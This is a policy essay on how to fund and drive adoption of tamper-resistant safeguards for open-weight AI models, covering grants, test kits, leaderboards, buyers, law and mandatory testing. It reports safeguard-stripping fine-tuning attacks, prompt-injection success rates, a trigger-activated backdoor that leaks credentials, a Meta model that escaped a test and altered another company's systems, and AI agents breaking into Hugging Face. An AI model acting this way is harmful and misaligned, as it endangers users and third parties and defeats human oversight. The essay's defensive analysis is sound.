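The largest is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, it has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It aims to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, so it would suit work on refusals that survive fine-tuning better than work on filtering. It isn't fully independent of the labs, since OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft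 and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. In February 2026 the government expected a second round, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar program this year. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported that a smaller British program, the Challenge Fund, offered £5 million for work on AI security and misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* set grants at £50,000 to £200,000 and asked for research that would not otherwise happen, a condition that tamper resistance fits well.

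Labs have also set up a joint fund, the *AI Safety Fund*, which has had just over $10 million since 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, runs it. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund independently at first and limited the first round of grants to research on models already in use, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Forum took over in 2025 after Meridian announced that it was closing.

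In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Most of the projects were about evaluating models or detecting threats, and none was about filtering training data. The closest was probably FAR.AI's project on the "safety-adversary gap". The forum plans to spend the rest of the fund's money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, which may or may not include work on tamper resistance.

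The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences supports both funds, and the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Packard and McGovern foundations support the labs' fund. The forum names these donors but doesn't say how much each gave, so it's hard to tell how much that fund depends on the labs. Philanthropists have no product to protect, so they are well suited to fund experiments whose failure a company might not want to report.

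Thinking Machines offers the smallest grants but describes the problem most directly. It gives up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service, and its suggested topics include tamper-resistant training and classifiers for hazardous data. It also invites negative results, including proofs that some kinds of lasting safeguard are impossible. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack cost $200, so $50,000 would pay for about 250 like it, though Tinker's prices will differ. The credits suit research on finished models and on attacks, but they can't pay for a pretraining run, which filtering research eventually needs.

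An insurer could spread the cost across the industry. Trout would prefer to run his compulsory insurance through a mutual owned by the AI developers. Members would then in effect fund safety research together, and none could benefit without paying. He adds that insurers wouldn't fund speculative techniques with no bearing on their policyholders' existing products. A mutual made up only of closed labs would therefore have little reason to fund safeguards for published weights. One that also covered Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's open models would have more reason to, but Trout's proposal excludes deliberate misuse.

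| Funder | Current sums | Who controls it | Could it pay for a large training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in all, up to £1 million each | UK government body, with labs among the backers | No, but it offers cloud computing |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million in all, up to £200,000 each | UK government body | No |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in all, over $5 million in the December 2025 round | The labs' own forum | No |
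| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 each, in credits | An open-weight developer | No, the credits pay for fine-tuning |
| Joint insurer | None yet | Its member companies | Possibly |

Delaney and colleagues describe leading models as taking tens of millions of dollars of computing to train. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put £15 million at about $20 million, so the Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million. That might not be enough to train a matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models at that scale. These funds can pay for many small experiments and perhaps a few medium-sized ones, which leaves tests on very large models to the companies already training them.

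### Would data, classifiers or computing do more than money?

A closed lab's most valuable contribution may be results that cost it little extra to produce. A lab that already filters the training data for its own models can attack one of them with adversarial fine-tuning and publish how much work it took to restore the missing knowledge. By the earlier estimate, the attack would cost about $20,000 for a model with 700 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the cost of training. The test would be less precise than a proper experiment because the lab would have no otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data for comparison. Other developers would still learn more from it about filtering at scale than from anything they can now read, especially if the lab also published the filter's settings and failures.

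Computing would help universities and nonprofits most. Many labs give researchers credits to send requests to their closed models, but these credits are nearly useless for studying tampering because the researchers can't change the weights. Cloud computing is much more useful, and the Alignment Project offers both. A lab could also let outside researchers fine-tune a filtered version of one of its models on the lab's own computers, so they could test tamper resistance on a large model without the lab publishing it.

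A good classifier could save every open-weight developer from having to hire weapons specialists. Because an attacker could use it as a search tool, a lab would probably share it only with developers it trusts. The classifier would then no longer be a public good, and those left out may include some of the most likely hold-outs. The lab could keep the classifier and offer to run it on other companies' training data, but few developers would hand that data to a competitor.

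In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share information with each other about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in dangerous capabilities. The LessWrong author saw no sign that the agreement covered safety techniques. A former OpenAI employee told the author that breakthroughs tend to spread informally between labs, but the author doubts that they reach companies in China this way. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai would probably depend on what the labs publish.

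Money is most useful for work that small teams can do, such as inventing methods, finding better attacks and checking other people's claims. The AI Safety Fund rejected roughly nine in ten proposals in its last round, so people are ready to do more, though not all of those proposals would have been worth funding. Researchers inside labs are more likely to be short of time than money. If they leave results unpublished mainly because writing them up takes too long, a lab could help open-weight developers a lot by paying a few people to document the filters it has already built and tested.

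## What could make adoption more likely?

Research gives developers more safety methods to choose from, but each developer still weighs the benefits to itself against the burden of adopting them. Ready-made materials can reduce that burden, and reporting norms, buyers, laws and government money can increase the benefits. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on open-weight developers, so most of the evidence comes from related cases.

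### Datasets and test kits

A developer that reads a paper on filtering still has to build and run the filter. If someone publishes a filtered dataset, other developers can train on it with the tools they have, which saves them compute and engineering work. Using the dataset can also lower the risk of a spoiled training run if somebody has already trained a good model on it.

In the earlier invented example, a start-up stood to gain 4 million dollars from a filter that would cost it 5.5 million. If a ready-made dataset saved the 0.5 million for compute and 0.8 million of the 1 million for engineering, the cost would fall to 4.2 million, and the start-up would still decline. If a published model trained on the same data also lowered the risk of ruining the 50-million-dollar run from 5% to 3%, the cost would fall by another million to 3.2 million, and the start-up would adopt the filter, which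 it would not have done with either saving alone.

A filtered dataset mainly helps universities and start-ups that pretrain on public text. Large developers such as Alibaba and Google assemble their own data and keep it secret, so they would need a classifier to filter it themselves. An attacker could use the same classifier to find hazardous text. Publishing a filtered dataset could also help attackers if the original is public, because anyone can compare the two to find what was removed. Much of the removed text would be harmless, but the share that is hazardous would be far higher than in the whole dataset.

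Test kits make it easier to find out how dangerous a model becomes once someone removes its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides free code that removes a model's safeguards in several ways, then measures its biochemical and cyber abilities, its refusals and the quality of its writing. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous ability between the stripped and intact versions. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size.

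The kit makes it cheaper for developers to produce figures that outsiders can compare, but the gap is the wrong one to use. The table shows made-up scores for three models' dangerous ability.

| Model | Intact | Stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 5 | 60 | 55 |
| Filtered data and refusal training | 5 | 25 | 20 |

The model that never refuses has the smallest gap and is the most dangerous as released. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would probably have had almost no gap on SaferAI's cyber tasks, because it refused none of them. The stripped score is the better measure of what a developer gives attackers, and in this example only filtering lowers it.

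NVIDIA released a fuller package, Model Risk Bench, on December 1, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). It combines shared risk definitions, tests, and further training aimed at the weaknesses the tests find. Developers can download it for free and apply it to a finished model without a new pretraining run, but it can't replace filtering the pretraining data. The package is too new for its uptake to show whether this approach makes adoption more likely.

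### Reporting norms and leaderboards

A reporting norm would give developers a stronger reputational reason to filter. A developer that doesn't mention filtering currently loses little, because outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the filter or just didn't write about it. If developers answered the same questions with every release, people would notice when one left the filtering question blank.

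Templates for managing the risks of open-weight models already exist. The nonprofit Partnership on AI (2024) followed its 2023 guidance on releasing foundation models with a document on reducing the risks of open ones. The UK AI Security Institute has written an example checklist for developers to summarize how they manage the risks of an open-weight release. Companies' own frameworks are also spreading. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, though most such efforts are voluntary.

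There is little sign that templates alone change what developers do. The Partnership on AI's document was more than a year old when Casper and colleagues finished their survey, and nine of the ten developers still reported no tests of their models after tampering. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights. One company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release, and outsiders can't check whether a company has followed its own framework.

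Claims about open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can test the published weights. A useful checklist entry on data filtering would give the subjects filtered, the share of documents removed, the attack the developer tried, and the number of fine-tuning tokens it took to restore the knowledge, so that an outside group could repeat the attack. A checklist that recorded only whether the developer filtered its data would mostly reward good descriptions of filtering, whether or not the filtering worked.

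Leaderboards put more pressure on reputation because they rank companies against each other. The Frontier Hazard Tracker from Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, was one of two released on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks, and its results are free for anyone to reuse. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Attackers who hid malicious instructions in material a model was processing succeeded 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", but the announced categories do not include resistance to fine-tuning.

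Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the other leaderboard, which scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It tests open-weight models on local machines, without companion filters, to imitate what a motivated misuser would face. But a real misuser could also remove the refusals that the leaderboard scores. A developer could rank higher by doing more refusal training, while a pretraining filter would help only if it also made the model refuse more precisely.

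A serious objection to using tests to spread deep safety training is that companies improve whatever they are ranked on, so a refusal index could draw money away from safeguards that last. The remedy is technically simple. Testers can try to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model without asking its developer, and each leaderboard could add a column for how the model scores afterward.

### What buyers and platforms ask for

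Buyers affect the customers term, and they can influence developers that their government can't regulate. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a November 2026 congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to AI models, 60% of American token requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. If American companies demanded safeguards that last, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to supply them.

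The most detailed guidance for such buyers is a joint paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which Scovetta (2026) announced on October 16 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The paper covers 30 types of risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. It advises companies to check a model's cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file is the one the developer published, before they test how the model behaves. If there is no signature, they should record that as an open risk. They should also put their own filters, access limits and human oversight around the model.

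This advice protects buyers from models that someone else has tampered with. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery demonstrated the danger by hiding a backdoor in an Alibaba model using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When a coding tool ran the altered model, a trigger caused it to hand over project credentials. But a signature doesn't make the weights harder to alter, so a misuser can still download an authentic model and strip out its safety training.

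Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in their guidance that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance. Buyers who understood this might ask for refusals that survive ordinary fine-tuning, though probably not for resistance to deliberate attack.

So far, buyers seem to want things other than safety. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the congressional researchers that they choose models on performance, cost, latency and flexibility. Airbnb praised the "full flexibility" of open-weight models. DoorDash said it treats model output as untrusted and relies on overlapping guardrails, so it has less need for the developer's own. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight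 models. Maor (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organizations adopt these models without addressing the risks. Three companies and a few news reports can't represent every buyer, but none of these buyers named safety as a criterion.

Hosting platforms could set conditions more quickly than thousands of separate buyers. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025, far too many to test. But most are altered versions of a small number of originals, so a platform could ask only the developers of large new base models for a completed checklist and a tampering test. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that platforms could also halt downloads of a dangerous model, which can slow its spread but can't recall existing copies.

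Platforms currently check models mostly for integrity. NVIDIA, for example, signs and audits the models it packages for customers to ensure that they run as their developers intended. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NVIDIA expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the deal goes through, NVIDIA would own the main platform for open-weight models while publishing its own models and helping to write the guidance for buyers. That would put it in a strong position to require tampering tests. But it has campaigned against restrictions on open models, and a platform that demands more than its rivals may lose uploads to them.

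### What the law asks now

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats a model as open if the developer publishes its weights, architecture and usage information under a license that lets people use, modify and redistribute it. The developer's obligations then depend on whether the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

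| Duty under the AI Act | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on copyright | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation with adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | No | Yes |

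The Act does almost nothing to make safeguards more valuable to developers of smaller open models. Developers of the largest open models face more legal risk under it, because the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, that power began in August 2026.

The Act doesn't prescribe tamper resistance, but the voluntary Code of Practice for complying with it comes close. For models with systemic risk, the code calls for safeguards, such as filtering training data, that are robust to attacks including fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. Özcan and colleagues add that the code emphasizes precautions before release and warnings to downstream users. Mistral, the French open-weight developer, reportedly committed to the code, while Meta refused to sign it. Whether the code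 has led any company to filter more of its data is unknown.

American policy may slightly favor publishing weights without safeguards. The Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for frontier models in August 2026. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the review exempts American open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, believes that Chinese open models are exempt too.

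He illustrates the problem with two versions of one Meta model. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside tester's misconfiguration, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which the review would apparently not cover. Under such a rule, a developer can avoid scrutiny by publishing a model, even if its safeguards would fail within a day.

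Chinese law doesn't have this gap. The rules on generative AI services that China adopted in 2023 apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues reviewed them in July 2025 and found that the rules dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for the dangers of advanced models. The rules probably give a Chinese developer good reason to train refusals on forbidden content and much less reason to filter virology papers. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI comes closer to requiring tamper resistance, but it is voluntary.

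### Mandatory testing

The mandatory tests that Dario Amodei proposed in his July 2026 post for Anthropic would check models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. A rule like this could do more for adoption than any other measure here. If a model would fail the test without a filter, its developer would need the filter to release it at all, and the lost customization and engineering time would look small compared with the value of the release.

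That holds only if the testers attack the model first, because otherwise a developer could pass with refusal training alone. The UK AI Security Institute already calls such worst-case tests a crucial step before an open-weight release. They are also a better answer than MacCarthy's to the complaint that safety rules for open models are pointless because users can strip the guardrails. He replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning and distillation (training a new model on another model's outputs). This understates the difference, since a closed provider runs its own fine-tuning service and can refuse a customer.

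Critics also object to the burden. The investor David Sacks derided the idea as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driver's licenses, and Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that models would wait in long queues for approval. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's position defensible in principle, but notes that Anthropic is well capitalized. A fixed testing cost hurts a start-up more than a large lab, and Anthropic has no open-weight models that approval would delay.

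Amodei's version would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which answers much of this objection. The exemption has to depend on what the model can do, not who made it, because a small team can fine-tune a large company's model into something dangerous. The burden also depends on how deep the test goes. The developer could remove the refusals and run a public kit itself, and a government laboratory could take over the more expensive harmful training. The main burden on the developer would then be delay. Z.ai voluntarily accepted a two-week delay for GLM-5.3.

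Support for stricter rules doesn't divide neatly between open and closed companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported on November 30 that the leaders of both companies had again called for tighter controls on advanced AI. But OpenAI had also signed the July letter defending open weights, which had 235 signatories by August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

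### Rules that stop at the border

A national rule reaches the companies the country can punish. MacCarthy wants the United States to ban models that fail their tests. He points out that people usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services, and American law can reach both. The ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't go. He also quotes the journalist Tony Peng's counterargument that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users.

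Both can be right, because a ban would deter casual misusers and nearly all businesses, while a determined group would find a copy. Khawam (2026) takes a similar view of export law in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He thinks it can still work at certain chokepoints, even though developers lose control of their models once they publish them. The effect on developers matters more for adoption. A Chinese company that stood to lose its American users would have reason to pass the test, even if American law could never fine it. MacCarthy also sees access to the American market as leverage in talks with China.

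The amount of leverage depends on how much Chinese developers value that market. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that Chinese labs produced 73% of tokens on OpenRouter in the latest week it covers, and American labs 19%. OpenRouter handles only a small part of all AI use, though. Many downloads bring the developer no revenue, and a company that gives its model away to win users elsewhere might accept losing that market.

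Licenses are even less effective. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the license forbade it. A license clause against removing safeguards would bind honest companies but do little to stop anyone else.

Strict rules can also drive legitimate users toward less restricted foreign models. The Indian Express reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with a commercial American model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. It then turned to GLM-5.2, whose readiness to help with hacking had worried evaluators but was what the defenders needed. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica says that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious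 actors elsewhere.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it serves China's interests too. The evidence for filtering is also strongest in biology, so the available methods would suit an agreement limited to biology better than a general one. China might limit the spread of its models for other reasons. According to the newsletter siliconsandstudio, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering restrictions on overseas access to the country's leading models.

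### Paying for safer open-weight models

A country that can't regulate another's developers can try to produce better models than theirs. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should do this, noting that it has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and released 59 significant models in 2025, compared with China's 35. The United States could also share its safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

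Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment, in which a government promises to pay a set sum for a product that meets published criteria and pays only on delivery. Donor governments used one to encourage the supply of pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. The payment would give developers a new financial reason to adopt safeguards. The start-up that would lose 1.5 million dollars by filtering would adopt the filter for any larger reward, provided the reward depended on using it. He thinks the whole program would need tens of billions of dollars.

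The prize's effect would then depend on its criteria, which he says should cover performance and safety. A prize for a strong model with good refusals would mostly reward what developers already do. To reward deep safety training, the government would have to attack each candidate model and require that restoring the dangerous knowledge cost an attacker at least a set amount. It would also have to hold back some of the money until outside testers had tried to break the safeguard.

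Hedlin also proposes that government agencies prefer secure American open-weight models when they need to customize or host a model themselves. This would help the customers term, and agencies could ask for tampering tests in their contracts without a new law. American models aren't necessarily safer, though. NVIDIA's Nemotron did worst on Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions.

His last idea is that closed labs should sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs. In Tsoy's terms, this would create the missing fee. A closed lab paid by open-weight developers would gain from making its outputs more valuable to them, and it could sell hazard labels or filtering advice in the same contract. The sales might also make rivals more capable but no safer, unless the contract required buyers to adopt a safeguard and test whether it withstands tampering.
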